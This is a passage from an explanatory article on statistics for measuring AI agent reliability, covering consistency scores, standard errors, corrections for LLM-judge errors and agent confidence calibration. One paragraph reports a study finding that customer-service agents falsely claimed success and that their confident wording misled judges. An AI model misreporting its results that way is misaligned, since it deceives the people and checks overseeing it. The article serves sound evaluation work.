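and average the result over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The refund agent scores 0.90 × 1 + 0.08 × 0 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.92. Another way to read this is that two runs of the same request lead to the same decision 96% of the time. The score is twice that share minus one.

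A test with five runs will give a slightly higher figure on average, about 0.94. Five runs cannot split evenly, so a request that the agent decides correctly half the time never gets its true score of 0. It scores 0.04 when the runs split three to two, 0.36 when they split four to one and 1 when they all agree. Its average score over many tests is 0.2, so the expected score for the whole test is 0.92 + 0.08 × 0.2 = 0.936.

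This formula replaces an earlier one that, according to Princeton, divided one estimate of the variance by another that was always smaller unless all runs agreed. Every task with mixed results got a negative score, which the software replaced with 0, so four successes in five runs scored the same as three. Four readers noticed the mistake in the preprint, and four successes in five now score 0.36. Outcome consistency scores from before the correction aren't comparable with later ones.

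The corrected score still records only whether each answer was right, so an agent that gives five different wrong answers to a question counts as perfectly consistent. It also favours agents with very high or very low accuracy, because their results cannot vary much. On Princeton's leaderboard, the least accurate of the 15 agents succeeds on 16.7% of tasks but has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than ten of the others.

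### Intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation, a measure from psychology and medicine, describes how much of the variation in results comes from differences between cases. It requires two variances. Count a correct decision as 1 and an error as 0, so that the refund agent's average is 0.94. The variance between requests is the average squared distance of p from 0.94:

between = 0.90 × 0.06² + 0.08 × 0.44² + 0.02 × 0.94² = 0.0364

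The variance within requests is the average of p(1 − p), which is zero wherever the agent always decides the same way:

within = 0.08 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.02

The intraclass correlation is the first divided by the sum of both, 0.0364 / 0.0564 = 0.65.

Mustahsan and colleagues recommend reporting the intraclass correlation next to accuracy. They follow a guideline that treats values below 0.5 as poor reliability, 0.5 to 0.75 as moderate and anything higher as good. They also argue that an improvement in accuracy is trustworthy only if the intraclass correlation rises too.

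The refund agent is a counterexample to that last rule. If the shop adds the instruction to count from the delivery date, the deadline errors disappear and the error rate falls from 6% to 4%, while outcome consistency stays at 0.92. But the requests now differ less from each other (the variance between them drops to 0.0184), so the intraclass correlation falls from 0.65 to 0.48. Under the guideline, the agent's rating drops from moderate to poor even though the agent has not got worse in any way.

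The same effect appears in the measurements of Mustahsan and colleagues. They ran each question 64 times, using all 165 questions of GAIA and 50 of the 824 in FRAMES, a benchmark of questions that require facts from several documents. The intraclass correlations ranged from 0.304 to 0.774 on GAIA and from 0.496 to 0.735 on FRAMES. The last column of this table is a calculation from their published variances, using the fact that (2p − 1)² equals 1 − 4p(1 − p):

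| Test | Model, with web search | Accuracy | Intraclass correlation | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, easiest level | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.561 | 0.69 |
| GAIA, easiest level | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 0.78 |
| GAIA, hardest level | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 0.83 |
| GAIA, hardest level | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 0.62 |
| FRAMES | GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.735 | 0.75 |
| FRAMES | GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.496 | 0.64 |

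Mustahsan and colleagues take GPT-5's higher intraclass correlation on the hardest GAIA questions (0.629, against 0.304 for GPT-4o) as evidence that it is the more consistent model. But its outcome consistency was lower. GPT-4o failed almost every question almost every time, so its results barely varied, whereas GPT-5 solved some questions reliably and others only occasionally. GPT-5's results on the same question varied more than twice as much as GPT-4o's. Its intraclass correlation was still higher because the differences between questions were larger by an even greater factor. On FRAMES, GPT-5 was less consistent than GPT-4o by both measures, despite its higher accuracy.

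Some of the variation within questions may not come from the models' judgement. Mustahsan and colleagues counted runs that failed or took longer than two minutes as wrong answers, and they did not check how consistently the language model used for scoring marked the same answer. Tests with few runs also tend to overstate the intraclass correlation, because chance differences between questions look like real ones. For GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, the estimate was 0.428 after two runs and stabilised only after about 32 runs, compared with 8 to 16 at the easier levels.

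### Stable errors and majority votes

The two requests near the deadline get full marks for outcome consistency, and taking a majority vote over several runs does not help with them either. A vote only removes errors that occur in fewer than half the runs, and it makes matters worse where they occur in more than half:

| Probability of an error in one run | Probability that a majority of five runs is wrong |
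|---|---|
| 10% | 1% |
| 30% | 16% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 84% |
| 100% | 100% |

With majority voting, the refund agent would still make 8 × 0.5 + 2 = 6 errors per 100 requests, at five times the running cost. Adding different models to the vote may help if they make different mistakes. But Rabanser and colleagues warn that classical results on combining systems assume independent errors, and that language models often share training data and fail on the same things.

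The shop could use the five runs to reduce wrong decisions by passing every request on which they disagree to its staff. The five runs disagree on 94% of requests with conflicting evidence, so staff would receive 7.5 of the 8 such requests in every 100. The agent would decide the other 0.5 and be wrong half the time. Including the deadline cases, this leaves 2.25 wrong decisions per 100 requests instead of 6.

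### More requests or more runs

Suppose the shop draws M requests at random and runs each of them N times. Milletarì and Kundu separate two sources of randomness to derive how far the measured error rate is likely to be from the true one.

The first is the outcome of each run. For a request with success probability p, the share of correct decisions in N runs has a variance of p(1 − p)/N. Averaged over the kinds of request this is within/N, and taking the mean of M independent requests divides it by M again. The second source is the choice of requests. Even if the shop knew p exactly for every request in its test, another random draw would contain a few more or fewer hard ones. This contributes between/M, which does not depend on the number of runs. The two contributions add up:

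variance of the measured rate = between / M + within / (M × N)

The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one. For the refund agent:

| Requests | Runs of each | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 1.19 points |
| 400 | 5 | 2,000 | 1.00 points |
| 400 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.95 points |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.53 points |

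Running each of the 400 requests five times instead of once makes the estimate only slightly more precise. Using the same 2,000 runs on 2,000 different requests almost halves the standard error.

A common mistake is to treat 400 requests with five runs each as 2,000 independent results, which would give a standard error of 0.53 points instead of 1.00. Milletarì and Kundu show this with 20 simulated tasks, each run 20 times. The correct standard error was 7.3 points, but the naive formula, which treats every run as independent, gave 2.5. Mustahsan and colleagues print the naive formula early in their paper and the correct one later, and their reported intervals fit the correct one. For GPT-4o on the easiest GAIA questions, they report a margin of ±8.7 points, whereas the naive formula would have given ±1.4.

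They also give an example with a budget of 400 runs, where the variance between questions is five times the variance within them. Running 100 questions four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 questions 40 times each. By the same formula, running 400 questions once each would nearly halve the lower of these standard errors.

In a stratified test, the formula applies to each kind of request separately. In the invented example, all requests of one kind carry the same risk, so an extra run would then be worth as much as an extra request. Real requests with conflicting evidence will differ in risk, and the shop cannot know by how much until it has tried many of them.

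### When repeats are worth their cost

A new request costs more than a new run, because someone has to prepare the records and settle the correct decision. If preparing a request costs $10 and a run costs $0.50, then 400 requests with five runs each cost $5,000, while 2,000 requests with one run each cost $21,000. For $5,000 the shop could instead test 476 requests once each, with a standard error of 1.09 points, slightly worse than the 1.00 points from the repeats. The number of runs that gives the most precision for the money is

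√((cost of a request / cost of a run) × (within / between))

which here is √(20 × 0.02 / 0.0364), or about three. When no further cases exist, as with a published benchmark, additional runs are the only way left to reduce the error.

Repeats also help show which errors are systematic, and the shop can save money by running every request once and then rerunning only the failures four more times. In a batch of 100 requests with six failures, that takes 24 extra runs instead of 400. The two deadline requests will fail every time, while each of the other four has only a 1 in 16 chance of failing all four reruns. Five failures in a row still don't prove that an error is systematic, since a request that the agent gets wrong 80% of the time will fail five times in a row in about a third of cases. The shop also has to keep the extra runs out of its error rate. If it removed every failure that later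 came out right, the rate would fall to about 2% without any change in the agent.

Finally, repeats help in comparing two agents on the same set of tasks. Taking the difference on each task cancels much of the variation between tasks, so chance in the individual runs, which repeats average out, matters more. On Thinkingbox's booking tasks, Milletarì and Kundu report success rates of 53.4% before the extra training and 62.7% after it, with standard errors of 3.3 and 3.5 points. Treating these as unrelated measurements would give the 9.3-point gain a standard error of 4.8 points, compared with 1.1 points for the task-by-task comparison.

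Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much scores on SWE-bench Verified vary by chance. They tested three models, each with two sets of surrounding software and at two temperatures, and ran all 500 tasks ten times in each of the 12 configurations, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Within a configuration, the highest and lowest of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation was typically 1.5 points, and it was no smaller at a temperature of zero. With that much variation, two runs of the benchmark by the same agent will differ by more than two points about a third of the time. Many claims of progress rest on differences of two or three points between single runs, so some of these differences may be due only to chance.

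Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many runs each agent needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level:

| Real difference | Runs needed per agent |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 36 |
| 2 points | 9 |
| 5 points | 2 |

These numbers assume the typical standard deviation and apply only to those 500 tasks. Even 36 runs would not show that the better agent is also better at other programming work. The models tested scored between about 16% and 64% on average, and the score of an agent that solved nearly all the tasks would vary less from run to run.

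### Stability of 15 models

The broadest study of agents' stability so far, by Rabanser and colleagues, uses both kinds of retest. It covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents worked on GAIA and on the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that have no known faults. Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions, then again with reworded instructions, injected tool faults and changes to data formats, such as "2:00 PM" in place of "14:00:00".

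Outcome consistency was modest, ranging from 0.55 to 0.87 on Princeton's leaderboard, and the newest models did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. The latest models are clearly more accurate than their predecessors, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did not score higher for overall reliability on GAIA. However, models' stated confidence now matches their actual success noticeably better.

Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and therefore vary more. The pattern may also come partly from how consistency is scored, since a weak model that fails the same tasks every time counts as consistent. Similarly, removing the faulty τ-bench tasks raised accuracy but did not reliably raise consistency, perhaps because a task that no agent can pass produces the same result in every run.

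To measure robustness, Rabanser and colleagues divide an agent's accuracy under the changed conditions by its normal accuracy, and cap the result at 1. On the leaderboard, scores for rewording range from 0.76 to 0.96, while most agents score close to 1 for tool faults and new formats. The researchers find it counterintuitive that models handle technical failures well but do worse when the phrasing changes.

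The ratio can make a serious loss look small. If rewording doubled the refund agent's error rate from 6% to 12%, its accuracy would fall from 94% to 88%, and its robustness score would still be 0.94. If the agent made the same number of errors after the rewording, but on different requests, it would get a perfect score of 1. A shop that wants to know how wording affects the agent's decisions should compare the error rates directly and look at which decisions changed.

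The fault test may also have been milder than its 20% fault rate suggests. In the published pseudocode, the software responds to each injected fault by trying up to three times to complete the call, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%, and returns an error to the agent only if all three attempts fail. That happens in 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of cases. If the software matched the pseudocode, the agent had to deal with an error in only about 2% of calls, so its high scores are weak evidence of how it would cope with a tool that is often down.

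The two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, as the researchers acknowledge, and each of the 26 airline tasks accounts for almost 4% of the result. The researchers also warn that agents may be less reliable at temperatures above zero, which some agents need for their best accuracy. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview, run with nano-agent, solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature but only 20.4% at zero. A test at zero is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will perform at another temperature in real use.

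Rabanser and colleagues also measure how consistently an agent takes the same path. One score compares how often each type of action occurs, and another compares the order of the actions. Suppose the refund agent opens the order record, then the photographs, then the courier's report, and refuses the refund. In the next run, it reads the courier's report before the photographs. The first score is a perfect 1 because the actions are the same. The second is 0.5 because two of the four positions must change to turn one sequence into the other. All 15 agents on the leaderboard score higher for the choice of actions than for their order.

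Varied paths can be useful. An agent that knows several ways to solve a problem may get past an obstacle that would stop an agent that knows only one, and a brainstorming tool would be useless if it always produced the same ideas. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and advise leaving path consistency out where variety is welcome. But their standard consistency score gives one third of its weight to path consistency and another third to how steady the agent's costs are. As a result, an agent with 80.0% accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.85 scores 0.77, while an agent with 27.6% accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.69 scores almost the same, 0.76.

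The path an agent takes to a decision counts towards its rate of judgement errors only where a rule prescribes that path. The agent can read the courier's report before or after the photographs. But if the shop's policy requires an identity check before the agent opens a customer's account, an agent that sometimes opens the account first is making an error, even when it then decides the refund correctly.

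## Correcting for a scorer that makes mistakes

When a test has an answer key, a program can compare the agent's decisions with it. But suppose the shop wants to know the error rate on last month's 10,000 live requests. Nobody has written down the correct decisions, and staff would need weeks to check them all. Longer tasks take even longer to check. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, reports that many evaluations have switched to LLM judges because human review is expensive. An LLM judge is a language model that scores another system's decisions. Its score is a proxy score, meaning that it stands in for the quality of the decision.

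If a program can check the result directly, it is often a better scorer than an LLM judge. For *OpenComputer* (2026), human annotators reviewed 120 attempts at computer tasks. A program that read the final state of the application agreed with them on 113 attempts, while an LLM judge agreed on only 95. The judge saw a narrow window of the terminal and had to infer the rest. But nobody can write such a program for a refund request with conflicting evidence, so the shop needs people or an LLM judge.

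### Why the flagged share is biased

Two properties describe a scorer. Its sensitivity is the share of real errors that it flags, and its specificity is the share of correct decisions that it passes. Suppose the shop's judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97, and the refund agent's true error rate is 6%. On 10,000 requests, the expected results are:

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
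|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement errors | 480 | 120 | 600 |
| Correct decisions | 282 | 9,118 | 9,400 |
| All decisions | 762 | 9,238 | 10,000 |

The judge flags 7.6% of decisions as errors, and 37% of its flags are false. It wrongly flags only 3% of correct decisions, but there are so many correct decisions that the false flags outnumber the 120 errors it misses, so 7.6% is higher than the true error rate. Scoring a million requests would give the same 7.6%.

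The bias can go either way. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the point at which false flags and missed errors cancel out. In terms of the error rate, it is

(1 − specificity) / ((1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity))

which for this judge is 0.03 / 0.23, or 13%. Below that rate the judge makes an agent look worse than it is, and above it the judge makes an agent look better. An agent that was wrong 40% of the time would have only 34% of its decisions flagged.

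The judge's mistakes also make differences in the error rate look smaller. If the shop corrects the deadline error and the true rate falls from 6% to 4%, the flagged share falls from 7.6% to 6.1%, so a 2-point improvement looks like 1.5 points.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and the same algebra works for an imperfect judge. Flags come from errors that the judge catches and from correct decisions that it wrongly flags:

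flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

flagged rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the refund agent, the corrected error rate is (0.0762 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0462 / 0.77 = 0.06, which matches the true rate of 6%.

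The correction is only as good as the two properties that go into it. With the same 7.6% flagged, other assumptions about the judge lead to quite different answers:

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Corrected error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.97 | 6.0% |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 3.5% |
| 0.80 | 0.99 | 8.4% |
| 0.70 | 0.97 | 6.9% |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 5.3% |

A two-point error in the scorer's estimated specificity distorts the corrected error rate more than a ten-point error in its estimated sensitivity. This is because specificity applies to the 94% of decisions the agent gets right, while sensitivity applies only to the 6% it gets wrong.

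If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the formula's denominator (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) is zero. The judge then flags correct and wrong decisions equally often, so its verdicts contain no information about the error rate. When the denominator is close to zero, the correction magnifies every uncertainty. *PROBE* (2026), a study of whether agents comply with company policies, compared an LLM judge with human annotators on 207 cases. The annotators had disagreed with each other on only one further case, so the task was clear to people. They found violations in 20% of cases, while the judge flagged 77%, with 121 false flags and 4 missed violations. The judge's sensitivity was therefore 0.90 and its specificity 0.27, which gives a denominator of 0.17. The formula recovers the 20% here because sensitivity and specificity were calculated from the same 207 cases. On new cases,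 each percentage point of chance variation in the flagged share would move the corrected rate by almost six points.

### The calibration set

To measure the judge, the shop needs a calibration set, a sample of decisions that both the staff and the judge have scored. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw the sample at random from the decisions whose error rate the shop wants to know.
2. Have staff mark each decision as correct or wrong without seeing the judge's verdict.
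3. Calculate the sensitivity from the decisions that staff marked as wrong, and the specificity from the rest.
4. Correct the judge's flagged rate on all the other decisions, and calculate an interval that includes the uncertainty about the judge.

Staff can misjudge how accurate the judge is if they review a sample drawn from difficult cases, or only the cases the judge flagged. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, used an automatic scorer to measure how often models invent facts about things that do not exist. Under one prompt, 67% of the scorer's flags were right in a sample rich in difficult cases, compared with 96% in a balanced sample.

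Reviewing only the flags would show the shop what share of them are false, but not which errors the scorer missed. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, ran into a version of this problem when measuring how often language models recommend products that are not in a shop's catalogue. In a first round of labelling, the annotator chose from possible matches that the scorer under test had supplied, so any match it had missed could not appear. The scorer's estimated rate of finding real matches was 1.0 on the catalogue where it made the most mistakes, and Ravikumar discarded those labels.

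Suppose the shop's staff label 500 decisions. They find 30 errors, of which the judge flagged 24, and 470 correct decisions, of which it flagged 14. The estimated sensitivity is 24/30 = 0.80 and the estimated specificity 456/470 = 0.97. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate, which in terms of errors is

variance = [F(1 − F)/n + T² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − T)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

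Here F is the flagged rate among n decisions, T is the corrected error rate, and Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity. The calibration set contains m₁ wrong decisions and m₀ correct ones. For the shop, the standard error is 1.17 percentage points, so the 95% interval is about 3.7% to 8.3%.

About two thirds of this variance comes from uncertainty about the specificity and a quarter from uncertainty about the sensitivity. The first term accounts for only 9%, so an interval that left out the other two would look far too precise. Scoring more decisions with the judge shrinks only that first term. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, with 1,000 test cases and 200 calibration labels, intervals around the judge's raw score almost never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time. Their full method also adds one success and one failure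 to each count of the judge's results, so that a judge with no mistakes in a small sample is not treated as perfect.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the same labels in a simpler way. It measures how far off the judge is on average and subtracts the difference. On the 500 labelled decisions, the judge flagged 38 errors and the staff found 30, so the judge's rate was 8/500 = 1.6 points too high. Subtracting that from 7.6% gives 6.0%. A refinement, PPI++, gives the judge's verdicts more weight the more closely they track the human labels, and uses only the human labels if the judge is useless.

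Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen for any imperfect judge, provided the labels are a random sample of the decisions in question. They also show that PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as any estimator can be in that setting. Their formulas give these figures for the refund agent, with 500 human labels and 10,000 further decisions that only the judge has scored:

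| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.17 points |
| Human labels alone | 1.06 points |
| PPI | 0.93 points |
| PPI++ | 0.79 points |

The Rogan-Gladen estimate is less precise than an estimate from the 500 labels alone, because it uses the labels only to measure the judge's accuracy. The labels also provide a direct estimate of the error rate, since 30 of the 500 randomly chosen decisions were wrong. PPI and PPI++ use the labels for both purposes.

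With weak judges the gap is much wider. Chen and colleagues tested the methods on human votes comparing two chatbots' answers, using a random tenth of the votes as the calibration set. The judges' sensitivity and specificity added up to only 1.14 to 1.46. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 percentage points wide with Rogan-Gladen and 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++. By the standard formula, the 41 to 49 calibration votes alone would have given an interval of about 25 points. PPI++ therefore made better use of these judges than Rogan-Gladen did, but there was no visible gain over using the calibration votes alone.

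Rogan-Gladen has an advantage over PPI when the labels are old. After the holidays, the refund agent's error rate rises to 12%. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the judge flags 12.24% of decisions. Rogan-Gladen with the old calibration set gives (0.1224 − 0.03) / 0.77 = 12%, the correct rate. PPI subtracts the old bias of 1.6 points and gives 10.6%, which is too low because the judge's average bias changes with the number of errors there are to miss. Lee and colleagues recommend Rogan-Gladen for this reason, since calibration sets are expensive and people tend to reuse them.

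The choice therefore depends mainly on where the labels come from. PPI++ is more precise when the labels are fresh and come from the same population. If they come from a period when the error rate was different, only Rogan-Gladen is unbiased, and only as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity have not changed.

### Corrected rates below zero

The Rogan-Gladen formula subtracts the judge's false-flag rate from the flagged share. When real errors are rare, both numbers are small, and a small sampling error in the calibration set can make the result negative.

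Ravikumar used an LLM judge to decide whether each recommended title existed in the catalogue. For films, the judge flagged between 0.6% and 2.7% of the four models' recommendations as invented, and after the correction three of the four models had a rate below zero. The film part of the calibration set contained only 3 invented titles. Ravikumar attributes the negative rates to the small number of labels and keeps the raw rates as the main result. The published counts imply that the judge wrongly flagged one of the 40 real films in the set. That is a false-flag rate of 2.5%, which is higher than the total flag rate for three of the models. One wrong flag more or less would have changed the sign of some of the corrected rates.

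Replacing a negative rate with zero makes the estimate look valid but adds no information. The shop would need more labels, especially of correct decisions, because the false-flag rate is estimated from those.

The formula can also fail to give an estimate. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. Human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in 100 test conversations, but the automatic quality check had flagged none of them. Its estimated sensitivity was therefore 0, and because it flagged nothing at all, its specificity was 1. With these values the formula gives 0 divided by 0, and any true error rate is compatible with the result.

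The LLM judge behind this check missed far fewer problems than the figures suggest. It noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but the check that could stop a release used only crashes and a few fixed rules, not the judge's notes. A calibration set should therefore test the whole process that produces the reported rate, including the software that turns the judge's comments into a pass or a fail.

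### When accuracy differs between groups

A single sensitivity and specificity describe the judge's average performance on one mix of cases. Ravikumar's judge was wrong on 2.3% of film titles, 7.5% of local businesses and 21.8% of toys. If the shop measured its judge mostly on straightforward requests, it could easily use a specificity that is too high for requests with conflicting evidence, where even experts hesitate.

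Overall measures of agreement hide such differences. Crayton's scorer had an F1 of 0.916 (F1 is a common summary of a scorer's accuracy, with a maximum of 1), but its false-flag rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another. Each rate is based on only 48 responses, and the differences between prompts were not statistically significant, so part of the range may be due to chance. The scorer's errors had a clearer effect on a comparison of 300 matched cases. One way of pressing a model raised the share of invented claims by 9.3 percentage points according to the scorer, but by 2.3 points according to the reference labels, and the smaller increase was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Crayton used another language model for the reference labels, so humans have not checked the smaller figure either.

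F1 is also a poor guide because a rule that accepted every title as real scored 0.78 in Ravikumar's data, ahead of one of the serious candidates. For estimating a rate, the balance between the two kinds of mistake matters more than their total. Ravikumar's judge made 24 mistakes on 201 titles, but 16 were in one direction and 8 in the other, so they partly cancelled and its overall rate was off by only 4 percentage points.

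The remedy is to correct each group separately and then weight the results, as in a stratified test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a version of its estimator for groups in which the judge performs differently. But each group needs its own labels. When Crayton applied Rogan-Gladen to two prompts separately, with 48 labels each, the corrected difference was 3.2 points (interval −14.6 to 19.7).

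### Errors that the judge shares with the agent

A judge may well make the same mistakes as the agent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given the same answer. They understate the accuracy of stronger models.

Suppose the shop's judge also counts the 30 days from the order date. On all other requests it catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 3% of correct decisions. While the agent has the same misconception, the judge approves both wrongful refusals in every 100 requests. The shop then corrects the agent's instructions but not the judge's:

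| | True error rate | Flagged | Corrected with the old calibration set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 6% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| After the repair | 4% | 8.0% | 10.0% |

The agent has improved, but the flagged share rises because the judge now flags both correct approvals near the deadline, and the correction makes this error larger.

The shared misconception does not distort the corrected rate before the repair. Staff who know the rule count the two refusals as errors the judge missed, so the judge's measured sensitivity is 0.53, and the formula corrects for that. The corrected rate becomes unreliable when the shop applies this sensitivity to a different version of the agent, because that version makes different errors.

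*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) measures how often this happens with real agents. The main data are 20 pairs of versions of a coding agent, on 250 tasks from SWE-bench Verified whose outcomes are known from running tests. Three unchanged judges scored every version. In 32 of the 60 judge-pair combinations, the judge's errors differed detectably between the two versions in a way that distorted the comparison. The judges also accepted a larger share of the failed solutions from more capable agents, perhaps because those failures look more convincing. Correcting the new version's score with the old version's calibration increased the typical error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

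According to Li's formula, the Rogan-Gladen correction removes the shrinking of differences between versions but enlarges the distortion. It divides the distortion by the judge's sensitivity + specificity − 1, measured on the old version, which is always less than 1 for an imperfect judge. When two versions are close in quality, the distortion is most of the error, so the correction usually adds more error than it removes. After a change to the agent, the new version's decisions therefore need new labels.

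A persuasive agent can also mislead a judge. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined customer-service agents that claimed success when the database showed they had failed. Judges relied on the confident wording that made these false claims convincing. Detectors trained on the true outcomes found four to eight times as many of these cases as the best judge, for the same amount of human review. But Li randomly showed or hid a coding agent's closing message and found no sign that seeing it made judges accept more failures, so the effect may depend on the task.

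Adding more judges helps less when their errors are correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. By the usual formula, k judges whose errors have an average correlation of r are equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent judges. The ten judges are therefore equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and a hundred with the same correlation would be equivalent to fewer than five. Using a different kind of scorer may not help either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that LLM judges and another type of automatic scorer tended to make the same mistakes.

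### When the human labels are wrong

All these corrections assume that the human labels are correct. In the benchmark AgentRewardBench, people labelled whether web agents succeeded at their tasks. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that an expert rechecked 30 of the runs labelled as successes and found that 8 were failures. In one of these, the agent was asked to find an item with a picture of a desktop screenshot but chose one with a phone screenshot. The sample is small, but Li's study and others use the benchmark's labels as a reference.

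Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) apply the same algebra to people in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*. If the shop's staff recognise 95% of errors and mistake 2% of correct decisions for errors, they will report an error rate of 0.06 × 0.95 + 0.94 × 0.02 = 7.6%, which is as far off as the uncorrected judge's estimate. Correcting the judge with the staff's labels would give 7.6% rather than the true 6%.

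If the shop knows how often its staff are wrong, it can use the same formula to correct the error rate they measured. To find out how often they are wrong, it could have senior experts review part of the calibration set together. Choi and colleagues point out that one label per decision is generally not enough to determine the true rate when nobody knows how reliable the staff are. For an agent with few errors, it makes sense to have a second person check all the decisions marked as wrong and a sample of those marked as correct, because even a few correct decisions marked as wrong change the rate noticeably.

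### When labelling by hand is better

Every label that the shop spends on measuring the judge could instead count directly toward the error rate. Lee and colleagues derive how good a judge must be before Rogan-Gladen is the more precise use of a given number of labels, even if the judge scores unlimited decisions for free. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, their condition gives:

| True error rate | Sensitivity and specificity needed |
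|---|---|
| 50% | 85% |
| 6% | 95% |
| 1% | 99% |

Few judges meet this condition. None of the seven that Lee and colleagues tested on people's votes between chatbots did, although one did on an easier benchmark. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge each other's answers to multiple-choice questions, which makes 56 pairs of judge and judged model. Using the judge reduced the number of human labels needed in 6 pairs on text questions and in none on questions with images. Even a judge that was usually right could increase the number needed. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it would have required four times as many human labels as checking the answers by hand. GPT-5.5 is usually right, so a judge that accepts nearly all of its answers will also be right most of the time.

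These comparisons are about Rogan-Gladen. PPI++ does better, but with the judge's help each human label is still worth at most 1 / (1 − r²) labels used alone, where r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. For the refund agent, this limit is 1.9. If the agent's error rate were 1%, the limit would fall to 1.2 with the same judge, because nearly four fifths of the judge's flags would be false. When Li compared two versions of an agent using 80 labelled tasks, the judge narrowed the interval by only 5%, about as much as labelling nine more tasks would.

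The cost of running the judge also matters. In the shop's example, PPI++ with 500 labels is as precise as about 910 labels without a judge. Saving those 410 labels takes 10,500 calls to the judge, so the judge saves money only if a human label costs more than about 25 calls. That will often be true for a refund request that takes someone five minutes to assess. It will be true less often for a long agent run, because the judge has to read the whole run, which makes each call more expensive.

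Labelling by hand is better when errors are rare, when the judge is only moderately accurate, or when the agent changes so often that each calibration set soon goes out of date. It is also better when a few hundred labels are enough to make the decision.

The shop can still use the judge to choose which decisions people label. Of the decisions it flags, 63% are errors, compared with 1.3% of those it passes. Suppose staff label 150 decisions drawn at random from the flagged ones and 350 from the rest, and the shop weights the two error rates by the sizes of the groups:

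0.0762 × 63% + 0.9238 × 1.3% = 6.0%

The standard error is about 0.66 points, lower than for any of the other methods with 500 labels. If the judge is worse than the shop believes, the estimate becomes less precise but stays unbiased, because people decide which of the sampled decisions are wrong.

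## How far an agent's own account can be trusted

Checking decisions by hand takes a lot of work, so it would help if the agent could point out its own errors. An agent can say how confident it is that a particular decision is correct, or it can describe how it behaves in general, for example by agreeing or disagreeing with "I tend to refuse unclear requests" in a questionnaire. Anyone with an answer key can check a stated confidence against whether the decision was correct. A general description is harder to check because it has to match behaviour in situations the questionnaire doesn't cover.

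### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Suppose the refund agent gives its confidence in each decision, always as 98%, 85% or 60%. Staff check 1,000 decisions:

| Stated confidence | Decisions | Errors | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 836 | 28 | 96.7% |
| 85% | 114 | 12 | 89.5% |
| 60% | 50 | 20 | 60.0% |

The 28 errors in the first row include all 20 deadline errors. In those 20, the agent applies the wrong rule as confidently as it handles straightforward requests.

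Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the observed rate of success. To measure the calibration error, evaluators group the decisions by confidence, take the gap between confidence and share correct in each group, and average the gaps according to the size of the groups:

0.836 × |0.967 − 0.98| + 0.114 × |0.895 − 0.85| + 0.05 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.016

Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct decisions from wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct decision had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The refund agent scores 0.71.

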